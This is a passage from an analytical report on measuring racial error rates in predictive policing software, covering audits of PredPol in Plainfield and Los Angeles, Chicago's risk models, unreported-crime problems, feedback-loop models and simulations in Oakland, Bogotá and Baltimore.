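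An officer who knew Plainfield might have made the same predictions unaided. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that her officers thought their experience led them to similar predictions. The Plainfield data cannot show whether officers there would have done so, because nobody recorded where they would have gone without the software.

The same test might be possible in other cities. The police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, told The Markup that they had never passed the predictions on to individual officers. Patrols there can't have been following the forecasts, so an auditor could compare the predictions with crime reports even without dosage records. Some officers would have passed through flagged boxes by chance, but in Plainfield, including or excluding the visited boxes made no significant difference to the reporters' results.

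The Markup did not break the Plainfield results down by race. It had already matched the city's boxes to census data for the 2021 audit, so it could have compared precision or missed crimes between neighbourhoods, but the software anticipated only 34 crimes, which is too few for a convincing comparison. If half of the 336 crimes took place in mostly Black neighbourhoods and half elsewhere, and the software anticipated 7 percent of them in one half and 13 percent in the other, the gap could still be due to chance. A smaller role for chance would require data from a much larger city or from several departments.

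The study did lead people to criticise patrol software for its mistakes. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup that predicting crime where none occurs is destructive, because bad things can happen wherever police are sent. Dillon Reisman of the ACLU of New Jersey said the result showed how unreliable such tools are. Neither said that the software was wrong more often about one group than another, so their comments do not contradict the remark by Einarsson and colleagues.

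Geolitica, formerly PredPol, did not respond to the findings. SoundThinking, which was taking over its customers, said it had not bought the code that made the predictions. The Plainfield figures are therefore weak evidence of how accurate SoundThinking's ResourceRouter is.

### Official audits

Police departments have seldom run such tests themselves. *Policing by algorithm* (Lipton, 2020) reports on a survey of more than 50 agencies, none of which said it had examined how effective its software was.

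The civilian board that oversees the Los Angeles police asked its inspector general to review PredPol, which the department was using to predict car thefts and thefts from cars. *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, 2019) cited an earlier field trial for accuracy and did not check individual forecasts against later crimes. It also compared patrol time with crime totals. Officers spent 41 percent more hours in the boxes PredPol flagged in 2018 than in 2017, and vehicle crime fell by 3 percent.

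The reviewers declined to draw a conclusion from this because they could not trust the hours. The department had two systems for recording dosage, and their totals differed widely. For the Devonshire area, one system showed 3,877 hours in the year and the other 901. For Harbor, the first showed 9 hours and the second 373. The most-visited box in January 2019, with 458 visits, contained a police building, so officers arriving for work added to its dosage.

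In the same records, 74 percent of the 24,247 visits to flagged boxes that month lasted less than a minute, which suggests that most officers were just driving through. Apart from boxes with police buildings, the most visited ones tended to be in commercial areas. This is a problem for any audit that counts flags per resident, because a box can be flagged every day while the people who live around it hardly see a patrol.

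The inspector general analysed the racial makeup of the department's list of "chronic offenders", a person-based programme, but not that of PredPol's boxes. Of the 233 people active on the list, 31 percent were Black and 53 percent Latino. The reviewers compared this with arrests for violent crime, where the figures were 34 and 49 percent, and concluded that the two roughly matched. Arrests are a lenient standard because analysts had given people points for their arrests when drawing up the list.

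Chicago's inspector general was harsher about the Strategic Subject List and the model that replaced it. The office's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) called the scores unreliable, meaning unfit for everyday use rather than statistically invalid. The police had not updated the scores for nearly two and a half years. Neither the police nor the RAND Corporation, the research institute they had hired as evaluator, had evaluated four of the six versions. RAND evaluated the first version, but the police were using the fifth by the time it published the results.

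The investigators also explained that the model scored everyone whom the Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years and nobody else, so it could not flag a shooting victim who had never been arrested. The roughly 127,500 people whom Posadas counted in the public data with no arrest or gunshot wound had therefore presumably been arrested for something that the data did not list.

The Dutch police introduced the Crime Anticipation System in 2015 and came to use it nationwide. This place-based system forecast where and when the risk of incidents would be high. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined it in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The auditors found that nobody was checking the system for bias, and they recommended regular checks during both design and use. They did not measure bias themselves under any definition. According to the Dutch government's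 Algorithm Register, the police decided after an internal evaluation to phase the system out from 1 December 2025.

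## Why error rates are hard to measure for patrols

None of these audits compared error rates between racial groups. Police departments made that difficult by keeping poor patrol records or refusing to release them, but even an auditor with every file would face problems that ProPublica largely avoided when it tested COMPAS. A city could solve some of these problems by collecting better data, but not those that come from the arithmetic of patrols or from a choice about whom to count.

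### Crimes that a patrol prevents

A forecast is meant to direct an officer to a place where a crime would otherwise happen. If no crime happens during the patrol, either the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented the crime, and the records look the same in both cases. If every forecast were correct and every patrol prevented the predicted crime, the measured precision would be zero.

This can create a false difference between groups. Suppose the earlier table for the invented city of North and South describes a shift without patrols, when the forecast has a precision of 40 percent and a false-negative rate of 60 percent in both districts. Officers then visit every flagged box and prevent a quarter of the crimes in North's flagged boxes and half of those in South's. Measured precision falls to 30 percent in North and 20 percent in South, and the measured false-negative rate rises to 67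 percent in North and 75 percent in South. An auditor would conclude that the software works worse for South, although South's residents benefited more from the patrols.

The size of this distortion in real cities is uncertain. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Shreveport that found no statistical evidence of a fall in crime, and another in Pittsburgh that reported 34 percent less serious violence in temporary hot spots. According to research that Einarsson and colleagues cite, the effect of a visit can also last for hours. A box that nobody visits in the afternoon may therefore be quiet because an officer was there in the morning.

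Nobody can know what would have happened in a particular box if no officer had patrolled it. But an auditor only needs averages over many boxes, which a department can get by leaving some flagged boxes unpatrolled.

### Crimes that the police never hear about

When a burglary victim doesn't call the police, an audit counts a correct flag as a false alarm, or a miss as a correct decision not to flag the box.

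The US government estimates how often the police learn of crimes by asking a national sample of people about crimes against them, including those they did not report. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that the police learned of about 48 percent of violent crimes and 30 percent of property crimes. *Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location of Residence, 2020–2023* (Wang and Thompson, 2025) breaks down the survey's results for the previous four years by where the victim lived.

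| Share of crimes reported to police (%) | All areas, 2024 | Urban, 2020–2023 | Suburban, 2020–2023 | Rural, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 73.4 | 63.0 | 49.0 | 72.8 |
| Aggravated assault | 69.1 | 49.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Simple assault | 40.4 | 32.3 | 39.0 | 46.0 |
| Rape and sexual assault | 23.6 | 13.5 | 29.1 | 52.4 |
| Burglary and trespassing | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 43.8 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 75.0 | 72.7 | 76.5 | 81.4 |
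| Other theft | 25.4 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 31.4 |

Error rates are easiest to audit for car theft, because victims report most of it and reporting varies little by area. Burglary is harder to audit because more than half of it is missing from police records, though the missing share is about the same in cities, suburbs and the countryside. A forecast of sexual assault would be nearly impossible to check against police records.

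If victims report crime at the same rate inside and outside the flagged boxes, measured precision is roughly the true precision multiplied by the reporting rate. A racial gap in reporting would therefore look like a racial gap in precision. In 2023, the police learned of 56 percent of violent crimes against Black victims and 42 percent of those against white victims, so a forecast that was equally precise for both groups could have looked a third more precise for Black victims. In 2024, the figures were 51 and 48 percent, and the same forecast would have looked about 6 percent more precise for Black victims.

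These changes were not statistically significant, and the 2024 figures come from about half the usual sample because the government was testing a new questionnaire on the other half. A correction based on a single year's national figures could easily be wrong for a particular city.

An auditor also cannot assume that poor or Black neighbourhoods report the smallest share of crimes. Akpinar and colleagues describe a study in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim, and between 25 and 33 percent of assaults involving other racial combinations. Research has linked neighbourhood poverty to the reporting of simple assault, but not of robbery or aggravated assault.

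The survey is itself an imperfect measure of crime. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports that the old questionnaire gave a rate of 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 households for 2024, while the new one gave 138.0. Both versions cover crimes against people and households, so neither could help an auditor check forecasts of burglaries at shops and offices.

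### Crimes that police find because they are there

Officers on patrol discover some crimes that nobody would have reported, and they discover more of them where they spend more time. Simulations of patrols, including those in *FairSense* (2025) and *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), model this by making the discovery of a crime depend on where the police are.

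Patrols also discover crimes, which skews an audit in the opposite direction from deterrence. If an officer comes across a drug sale in a flagged box, the prediction counts as a hit when it would otherwise have counted as a false alarm. The same sale in an unvisited box leaves no record. If the software sends most patrols to Black neighbourhoods, it will look more precise there than it is, and it will seem to miss few drug crimes in white neighbourhoods because few officers are there to find them.

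The problem is much smaller for crimes with a victim. According to research cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024), victims or witnesses report about 80 percent of the crimes reported to police, and officers at the scene report about 6 percent. An auditor could leave out the crimes that officers discovered if the records identified them, but Plainfield's records did not.

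Drug sales and illegal gun possession usually have no victim to call the police or answer a survey. Even with better police records, researchers would need another source, such as a survey that asks people about their own drug use, to estimate how common these offences are in each neighbourhood.

### Whose error an empty box is

Suppose software flags a box for robbery, an officer spends 15 minutes there, and no robbery happens. Most of the residents are Latino, most of the shoppers are white, and the only person the officer questions is a Black delivery driver. An auditor who relies on census data would record a false positive for the Latino residents, most of whom never saw the officer.

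It is also unclear whom to count when police miss a crime. The victim is the obvious choice, but may live in another district. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018), a theoretical paper, counts offenders instead. It calls patrols fair if a person who commits a crime is equally likely to be caught in every district. This is close to requiring equal false-negative rates, so researchers have at least proposed such a standard for patrols. But the definition does not settle who is harmed when the rates differ, since policing that catches few offenders in a district is lenient toward them but neglects their victims.

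Counting victims instead of offenders can change the racial breakdown considerably. Tapp and Coen report the race of offenders in violent incidents as victims perceived it. When the victim could tell, the offender was of the same group in 61 percent of incidents with white victims, 63 percent with Black victims and 29 percent with Hispanic victims. If software missed a representative set of these crimes, auditors who counted victims would attribute many of the misses to a different group than auditors who counted offenders.

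An audit could reasonably count different people for different errors, because a false alarm mainly harms the people officers stop or watch, while a missed crime mainly harms its victim. Police often record the race of people they stop and of victims who report crimes, but they have no record of people whom officers only watch. An auditor has to decide on principle whom to count before any data can help.

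### Rare crimes and a fixed number of flags

Because departments flag a fixed number of boxes and serious crime is rare, most flags are wrong in every neighbourhood. An audit is still possible, but it takes longer. Suppose the software misses 80 percent of crimes in one group's neighbourhoods and 90 percent in another's. An auditor would need about 200 crimes in each group's neighbourhoods to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Plainfield's ten months of records contained too few, but a large city records that many burglaries much faster.

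Even with more data, false-positive rates would follow the number of flags, as they did in the invented city. Lowering the rate substantially in one district requires moving flags elsewhere or patrolling less. Precision and the share of crimes missed, however, can provide information that a count of patrols does not.

### Court scores have some of the same problems

In ProPublica's test of COMPAS, each score belonged to one defendant, so it was clear whose error to count. But the test used new charges as its outcome, and these are a poor measure of new crimes.

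Mayson's law review article *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) points out that most court risk scores predict arrest, not crime itself. It cites FBI figures for 2017, when police made an arrest in 45.6 percent of violent crimes and 17.6 percent of property crimes known to them. Victims report only about 30 percent of property crimes, so roughly one in twenty leads to an arrest. Outcome data for patrols are better in this respect, because a reported burglary enters police records even if nobody ever finds the burglar.

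The gap between arrests and crimes also affects comparisons by race. Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, combined arrest records with survey-based estimates of how often each type of offence leads to arrest. They estimated that for drug offences and drunk driving, police arrested Black men over 30 about 2.5 times as often as white men in the same age group.

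The researchers then calculated a widely used court score for each person. Among people with the same score, Black people had more arrests on average than white people. But when that score was low, Black people were estimated to have committed fewer crimes on average. When it was high, the result depended on how closely the researchers assumed arrests tracked offending. A score can therefore appear to underestimate Black defendants' risk when the outcome is arrest and overestimate it when the outcome is crime.

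Court scores also have a version of the deterrence problem, because when a judge jails a high-scoring defendant, no one can find out whether the score was right. Journalists and researchers have still calculated error rates for court scores, so imperfect outcome data cannot fully explain why critics of patrol software have not done the same.

### Studies that would measure error rates by group

The easiest design uses flagged boxes that no officer visited, as The Markup did in Plainfield. Elsewhere, the skipped boxes may not resemble the rest, because officers may ignore boxes they consider quiet or miss a visit while busy with a crime nearby. A department could avoid this by running the software for some months without showing anyone the forecasts. Officers would still patrol by habit, but the forecasts would not affect where they went.

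A stronger design withholds patrols from a few flagged boxes, chosen at random, by removing them from the list that officers see. Because the choice is random, these boxes resemble the other flagged boxes on average, and the crimes that victims report there show how precise the forecast is without a patrol. Comparing the withheld boxes with the patrolled ones also shows how much crime the patrols prevented in each group's neighbourhoods.

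An auditor would need to withhold about 1,900 boxes from patrol in each group to have an 80 percent chance of telling a precision of 4 percent from one of 6 percent. At ten boxes a day in each group, this would take about six months. Residents of those boxes would go without a patrol visit, which may be hard to defend when the forecasts are for shootings but easier when they are for thefts from cars.

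Police have run randomised trials that compare ways of choosing where to patrol. In one that Semsar and colleagues describe, software chose the 20 hot spots on some days and human analysts chose them on others. Officers patrolled the chosen places on both kinds of day, so the trial could not show what would have happened there without patrols.

For drug crimes and other offences that officers discover, a city would have to send a few patrols to random unflagged boxes. An analyst could then give more weight to crimes found in boxes that were less likely to get a patrol. If a patrol had a 90 percent chance of visiting one box and a 10 percent chance of visiting another, a crime found in the second would count nine times as much. Weighting cannot correct for boxes that never get a patrol. Einarsson and colleagues describe a related correction, proposed in 2018, for stopping feedback loops in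 training data.

Detailed victim surveys would show how much crime goes unreported. The US survey gives reporting rates for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas, which is too coarse for comparing neighbourhoods within a city. Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 people across the city's 19 urban districts, or roughly 500 in each. An auditor could use such figures to correct each district's precision and false-negative rates, but would have to assume that victims within a district are equally likely to report crimes in flagged and unflagged boxes. The survey would also need to ask where each crime took place, because people are often robbed away from home.

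### Forecasts trained to allow for unreported crime

Wu and Frias-Martinez compared the errors of crime forecasts by race in four US cities. Their paper is an exception to the remark by Einarsson and colleagues, but it appeared five months after the remark and tested experimental models rather than software that police had bought. The models used crimes reported in Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis in 2020, along with mobile-phone data on people's movements, to predict which census tracts would have a crime the next day. Baltimore has 200 tracts, and the average one covers as much ground as about 45 of PredPol's patrol boxes.

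The new model estimates the true number of crimes in a tract from past crimes and movements. It separately estimates the share that people report, using the tract's poverty and unemployment rates for property crime and a longer list of census figures for violence. During training, the model multiplies the two estimates and adjusts both until the product matches the number of reported crimes. To make a forecast, it drops the reporting rate and flags every tract whose estimated true crime is above the city's average.

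The researchers assigned each tract's result to its residents, so everyone in a tract that was flagged but had no recorded crime counted as a false positive. They then compared Black, Latino and Asian residents with white residents on four measures, including demographic parity and both error rates. Four cities, three groups and four measures gave 48 comparisons for each type of crime. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the racial gap shrank by more than 5 percent, relative to a similar model without the correction.

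| Measure | Property crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 83% | 92% |
| False-positive rate | 83% | 92% |
| False-negative rate | 50% | 75% |
| Residents of flagged tracts relative to residents of tracts with recorded crime | 58% | 83% |
| All four measures | 69% | 85% |

The gaps in demographic parity and false-positive rates shrank equally often, as one would expect if both mostly depend on the number of flags. For property crime, the gap in false-negative rates shrank in only half of the comparisons, so distributing flags more evenly does not necessarily narrow the gap in how often the software misses crimes.

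The correction also made the forecasts less accurate in most cases. Wu and Frias-Martinez measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of crimes found and runs from 0 to 1. For property crime, the score fell from 0.543 to 0.444 in Minneapolis and stayed at 0.362 in Chicago. For violent crime, it fell in all four cities, for example from 0.286 to 0.215 in Chicago.

Some of this loss may not be real. The model is designed on the assumption that reported crime is misleading, but the researchers acknowledge that they had only reported crime to test it against. If the model correctly flagged a tract where victims had not called the police, the test counted that as a mistake. The same problem affects the error rates by race.

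A tract with ten crimes, half of them reported, also looks the same in the model's training data as a tract with five crimes, all reported. Telling them apart requires assuming that census figures such as the poverty rate explain reporting, while past crimes and movements explain crime. If poverty also affects how much crime there is, the model's estimates may mix up differences in reporting with differences in crime. Mayson makes a similar objection to adjusting court scores, arguing that without knowing the true rates of offending, an analyst replaces one distorted picture with another. A survey of victims in each tract would show whether the estimated reporting rates are right.

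## Simulations in which the true crime is known

Few cities survey their residents closely enough to show where unreported crime takes place. In a simulated city, researchers decide where every crime happens. They hide some of the crimes from the forecasting software, to mimic those that victims don't report or officers don't record, and then compare the forecasts with the full list. They can therefore measure whose crimes the software misses as well as where it sends patrols.

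### Patrols compared with drug use

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded. They divided the city into 150-metre squares, forecast drug crime for each day of 2011 and counted how often the algorithm flagged each square.

"To Predict and Serve?" estimated where people used drugs in Oakland by combining a national health survey with an artificial list of residents that matched the city's census figures. Estimated drug use was spread across the city and varied mainly with population density, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are poor and non-white, as in other areas.

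The software reproduced the pattern in the police records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group.

Lum and Isaac judged this result by the crime benchmark and called policing discriminatory when its burdens are "disproportionate to the level of crime". If the survey had found that Black residents used drugs at twice the white rate, the same patrols would have met that standard but not demographic parity.

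The results also imply a difference in error rates, which Lum and Isaac did not calculate. If the groups used drugs equally and the software covered Black residents at twice the rate, it also covered Black drug users at roughly twice the rate, and so missed a larger share of white users. Lum made a related point in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), an article for her employer, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. She wrote that the algorithm would have failed at its task, because it would have sent police back to places they already patrolled heavily instead of revealing drug use they did not know about. But a higher false-negative rate for white drug users is an odd way to describe the harm, which falls on the Black residents under extra surveillance.

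PredPol's defenders replied that the company did not predict drug crimes or use arrests. Ferguson, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, called the study hypothetical and said Oakland was not doing what it described. Isaac and Lum responded in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that Oakland had budgeted $158,400 over two years for PredPol. The police cancelled the contract after an internal committee found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime and raised concerns about minority neighbourhoods.

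The claim that PredPol avoided predicting drug crime is also doubtful. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, quotes an email to the San Francisco police, from 2012 or 2013, in which PredPol's lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company predicted. Upturn's profile of the product also lists it, and four agencies in The Markup's audit later used the software to predict drug crime. As for arrests, Lum explained in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that the Oakland data also included reports of drug crime that led to no arrest.

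Even so, most agencies in that audit did not forecast drug crime, and the Oakland result provides little evidence of how unevenly police record burglary. Isaac and Lum chose drugs because a health survey gave them an estimate that did not come from the police. They acknowledged that such estimates are harder to find for property crime and violence.

Another objection is that the study placed every drug user at their home address, but people do not always use drugs at home. Lum answered that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession and that most drug use takes place indoors. Her answer supports her map of drug use, but a police chief could reply that officers on patrol rarely see what happens indoors, and that a department trying to break up street dealing needs to know where dealers sell. The health survey did not measure where dealers sell.

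### How a feedback loop grows

In the first part of their study, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols did not change how much crime the police recorded. They then repeated the forecasts, adding 20 percent to the recorded crime in every flagged box. The additions raised the next day's forecasts for the same boxes. Over the year, the predicted difference between flagged and unflagged boxes became much larger than in the original run. This part of the study does not depend on the estimates of drug use. Lum pointed out that even records that began as a fair sample of crime would become unrepresentative.

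Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) explained the process mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They modelled a city with two districts and one patrol as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each district. The balls represent the crime data, and the draw of a ball represents a forecast based on them. Every day someone draws a ball at random, the officer patrols the district of that colour, and the ball goes back into the urn. If the officer found a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.

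Suppose North and South have the same amount of crime, and a patrol has a 50 percent chance of finding a crime in either. By chance, the urn starts with three balls for North and two for South. The first three days might go as follows.

| Day | District patrolled | Crime found | North balls afterwards | South balls afterwards | Chance of patrolling North next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3 | 2 | 60% |
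| 1 | North | Yes | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | North | Yes | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| 3 | South | No | 5 | 2 | 71% |

Every record in this example is accurate. North's lead grew because officers were there more often to find crime. If South's ball had come up on the first two days, South could have taken the lead instead. Early luck determines the level at which North's share of patrols eventually settles. From this starting point, North has an 18 percent chance of ending up with more than four-fifths of the patrols and a 31 percent chance of less than half.

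When one district has more crime than the other, its share of patrols is certain to approach 100 percent eventually. This happens even if patrols find a crime on 11 percent of visits to North and 10 percent of visits to South, in which case North should get about 52 percent of patrols under the crime benchmark.

That result describes the long run, but how fast patrols shift matters to a city that replaces its software every few years. Suppose the two districts get equal patrols in the first year, and each year after that the department divides patrols in proportion to the crimes found in each district the year before. The ratio of North's patrols to South's then grows by a tenth each year, so it takes about 23 years for North to get nine patrols in ten. If North has twice as much crime as South, it gets eight patrols in nine by the fourth year. The urn changes more slowly because old data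 are never removed from it.

Real software can also be much quicker, because it ranks places and flags the top ones instead of drawing at random. With one patrol and no data except what patrols find, it would send the officer to North every day from the start, and South's crime would never enter the records. Chapman and colleagues (2022), whose work Semsar and colleagues describe, simulated PredPol on crimes scattered evenly at random. With police in the ten highest-ranked areas, clear hot spots had formed after 48 days, but none formed without the feedback. Semsar and colleagues object that ten areas would have received all the police even if the software had rated every area the same, so the experiment does not show whether the model or the small number of patrols caused the pattern.

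Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction, in which a crime found on patrol enters the data only if a second randomly drawn ball belongs to the district not patrolled. With three balls for North and two for South, the officer visits North with probability 3/5, and a crime found there enters the data with probability 2/5. For South, the probabilities are 2/5 and 3/5. The product is 6/25 for both districts, so North no longer gains from having more patrols. If North had twice as much crime, its balls would accumulate twice as fast and its share would settle at two-thirds, as the crime benchmark requires.

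A department could apply this filter to its records without access to the vendor's code, but would lose data. If the districts have equal crime, the filter discards about half of the finds when patrols are split 60 to 40, and 82 percent when they are split 90 to 10. The filter also assumes that officers are equally likely to notice and record a given crime in both districts. If they search young men in North and ignore them in South, the corrected data will still show more crime in North.

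Reports from residents weaken the loop because they come from both districts, regardless of where the patrol is. Ensign and colleagues found that these reports reduce runaway feedback but cannot remove it without a correction. Suppose North has 60 percent of the crime, and residents report an average of 0.6 crimes a day there and 0.4 in South. The patrol finds another 0.6 a day when it is in North, or 0.4 when it is in South. North's share of patrols then settles at about 65 percent, which is too high for its 60 percent share of crime but far below 100 percent. If the department used only residents' reports, North's share of patrols would be 60 percent, provided that residents of both districts were equally likely to call the police.

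### Crime that victims do not report

Vendors say they rely mainly on such reports. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova simulated a forecast that used only these reports. They took two figures for each of Bogotá's 19 urban districts from the chamber of commerce's survey for the first half of 2014. The share of residents who had been victims of a crime ranged from 5 to 18 percent, and the share of victims who had reported it ranged from 13 to 33 percent.

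The researchers generated six years of artificial crime with a self-exciting model like PredPol's. They deleted crimes at random until each district had the number the survey implied, and treated the remaining crimes as the true crime. Then they made a second list by deleting the crimes victims would not have reported.

One forecasting model learned from all the crimes and another only from the reported ones. On each of 189 days, each model flagged 50 boxes of one square kilometre, about 6 percent of the city. The researchers compared these with the true hot spots, the 50 boxes where the most crime was due that day. They repeated the whole simulation 50 times.

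The model trained on all crimes flagged about the right number of hot spots in each district, but the model trained only on reported crimes did not. In Usaquén, where only 13 percent of victims reported crimes, it flagged an average of 20.4 percent of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28 percent reported them, it flagged 126.1 percent, or 3.3 boxes too many on an average day.

Akpinar and colleagues also looked for the lowest level of crime that would get a box flagged. With complete data, this threshold was about 0.5 expected crimes a day in every district that regularly had hot spots. The researchers had shrunk the city's population by a factor of 40 to save computing time, so only the differences between districts are meaningful. With reported crime alone, the thresholds differed more from district to district.

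| District | Residents who were victims in six months | Victims who reported the crime | Lowest true crime rate that led to a flag (crimes per box per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

A box in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as a box in Kennedy to get a patrol. Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the city, but its residents were the least likely to report crimes to the police.

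This criticism is about unequal errors, and population plays no part in it. The software flagged only a fifth as many boxes in Usaquén as there were true hot spots, so it must have missed roughly 80 percent or more of them. In Kennedy, at least about a fifth of its flags must have been wrong. Even the model with complete data gave some districts many more flags than others, and the researchers treated that as correct because the districts with more flags had more crime.

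The researchers could not compare racial groups because they had no demographic data on the people in the survey. The errors did not follow class lines. Reporting rates were low both in Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and in Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums and had a rate of 17 percent. The districts that got too many patrols included middle-class Antonio Nariño and working-class Puente Aranda.

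In an American city, the same mechanism could produce a racial gap in either direction. The higher reporting rate among Black victims of violence would draw too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods, but reporting can also fall sharply. Desmond and colleagues, cited by Isaac, estimated that minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. Software that relied on those calls would have sent fewer patrols to these neighbourhoods even if crime had not fallen.

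The size of the reporting gap matters too. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation by Brantingham, a researcher affiliated with PredPol, who removed between 2 and 20 percent of the crimes from a dataset. The model's parameters changed noticeably only after a substantial cut, but adding 10 percent more crimes was enough to change them. His results suggest that small recording errors may do little harm, though he measured the model's parameters and not where patrols would go. The differences in Bogotá were much larger than those he tested, with a crime in Kennedy more than twice as likely to reach the police as one in Usaquén.

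A city that knows its reporting rates might try to correct the forecast by dividing each box's predicted crime by its district's rate. When Akpinar and colleagues tested this, most districts got about the right number of flags, but the software often flagged the wrong boxes within a district. Suppose two boxes in Usaquén each have ten crimes, and victims happen to report three in one box and none in the other. Dividing by Usaquén's reporting rate of 0.13 gives estimates of 23 and 0. A better correction would require a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas.

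A moving average of past crimes produced much the same errors as the self-exciting model, so a city could not have avoided them by choosing a simpler method.

### PredPol and simpler maps in Baltimore

Lum told Science News that she would prefer the police to keep using pins on a map, because anyone can see where the pins come from. She argued that software gives the same decisions undeserved authority. This is an argument for transparency, and it does not establish whether pin maps would distribute patrols more fairly.

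Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, starting on 1 January 2019, to compare PredPol's algorithm with a common kind of hot-spot map. The map places a smooth bump at the location of each past crime and adds the bumps together, so the highest points are where crimes cluster. Unlike PredPol's algorithm, it gives an old crime as much weight as a new one. One version of the map used the past month's crimes, and another used all crimes since the start of 2018, the same data that PredPol received.

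The researchers tried eight settings. The city had either 40 or 400 officers, the data covered either all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and victims reported either 40 percent of crimes or none. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime there, so two officers together detected 75 percent and three detected 87.5 percent. Crimes that officers detected or victims reported went into the data for the next day's forecast.

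They then compared Black and white neighbourhoods, classifying each by its largest group of residents, on two measures. The first was the average share of the city's officers that a neighbourhood received. It resembles demographic parity but does not adjust for population, so a neighbourhood of 500 people counts as much as one of 10,000. The second was the ratio of a neighbourhood's share of officers to its share of crime, a version of the crime benchmark. A neighbourhood with 4 percent of the officers and 2 percent of the crime has a ratio of 2.

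PredPol had the smallest racial gap in officers in five of the eight settings and the smallest gap in the ratio in six. The one-year map had the largest gap in officers in six settings and the largest gap in the ratio in seven. PredPol also detected the largest average share of crimes over the whole period in seven settings, but by the last day the one-year map was ahead in six.

Those averages hide a change over time. The table shows the number of settings in which each kind of inequality was growing.

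| Inequality | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, in share of officers | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, in ratio of officers to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Among all neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Inequality among all neighbourhoods generally changed faster under PredPol than under the one-year map. In most settings, the racial gap in the ratio also changed fastest under PredPol, but the racial gap in officers changed fastest under the one-month map in five of the eight settings. PredPol's early advantage might therefore disappear if a city used it for longer than 300 days, though this could depend on which measure the city chose.

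In every setting where a racial gap narrowed, patrols were moving towards the group whose neighbourhoods had fewer police at the start. A longer simulation might therefore have shown the gap closing and then opening again in the other direction. This differs from the steady drift in the urn because Baltimore's crime patterns changed during the year, and reports from new hot spots drew patrols away from old ones.

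The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the software learned from. A neighbourhood was over-policed if its share of officers exceeded its share of crime. When the software learned only from aggravated assaults, nearly all the neighbourhoods it over-policed most often were Black. When PredPol learned from all crimes, most of the neighbourhoods it over-policed most often were white, including Mount Vernon and Canton, and in most settings patrols moved further towards white neighbourhoods over time. However, all three methods over-policed Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood.

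The researchers treated the crimes in the police database as all the crimes that had happened, so their result does not show that white neighbourhoods in Baltimore get too many patrols in reality. If officers had spent years recording minor offences in Black neighbourhoods and overlooking them elsewhere, the database would exaggerate the Black share of crime, and heavy patrols in those neighbourhoods would look proportionate. The simulation can detect bias that the feedback loop adds, but not bias already in the records.

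Semsar and colleagues could also have compared errors by race. For each neighbourhood and day, they recorded the number of crimes and the number that officers detected, which is enough to calculate the share of crimes missed in Black and white neighbourhoods. They reported that share only for the city as a whole.

### Assumptions about patrols

How quickly a feedback loop grows depends on how much more crime the police record where they patrol, which the researchers had to guess. *FairSense* tested how much that guess mattered by adding feedback to the Bogotá simulation. It ran 105 combinations of settings, assuming that the police would discover 80 to 100 percent of crimes around flagged boxes and 20 to 50 percent elsewhere. On average, its measure of unequal patrols between districts rose from 0.7 percent to 21.5 percent. The assumed discovery rate outside the flagged areas accounted for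 69 percent of the variation in the results. Inequality grew less when the police learned about more crime without a patrol nearby, which fits Ensign and colleagues' finding about reports from residents.

Evidence from real cities suggests that the right assumption depends heavily on the type of crime. Isaac cites a 1998 study by Levitt, which found that in large American cities a 10 percent increase in officers per resident was associated with a rise of only about 1.5 percent in the reporting rate for household theft. Drug records respond much more strongly to policing. After the New York police changed their strategy in the 1990s, arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, most of them in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A loop based on theft reports should therefore be much weaker than one based on drug arrests. The Baltimore simulation assumed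 that each officer detected half of the crimes in a neighbourhood, which probably exaggerates the loop for theft.

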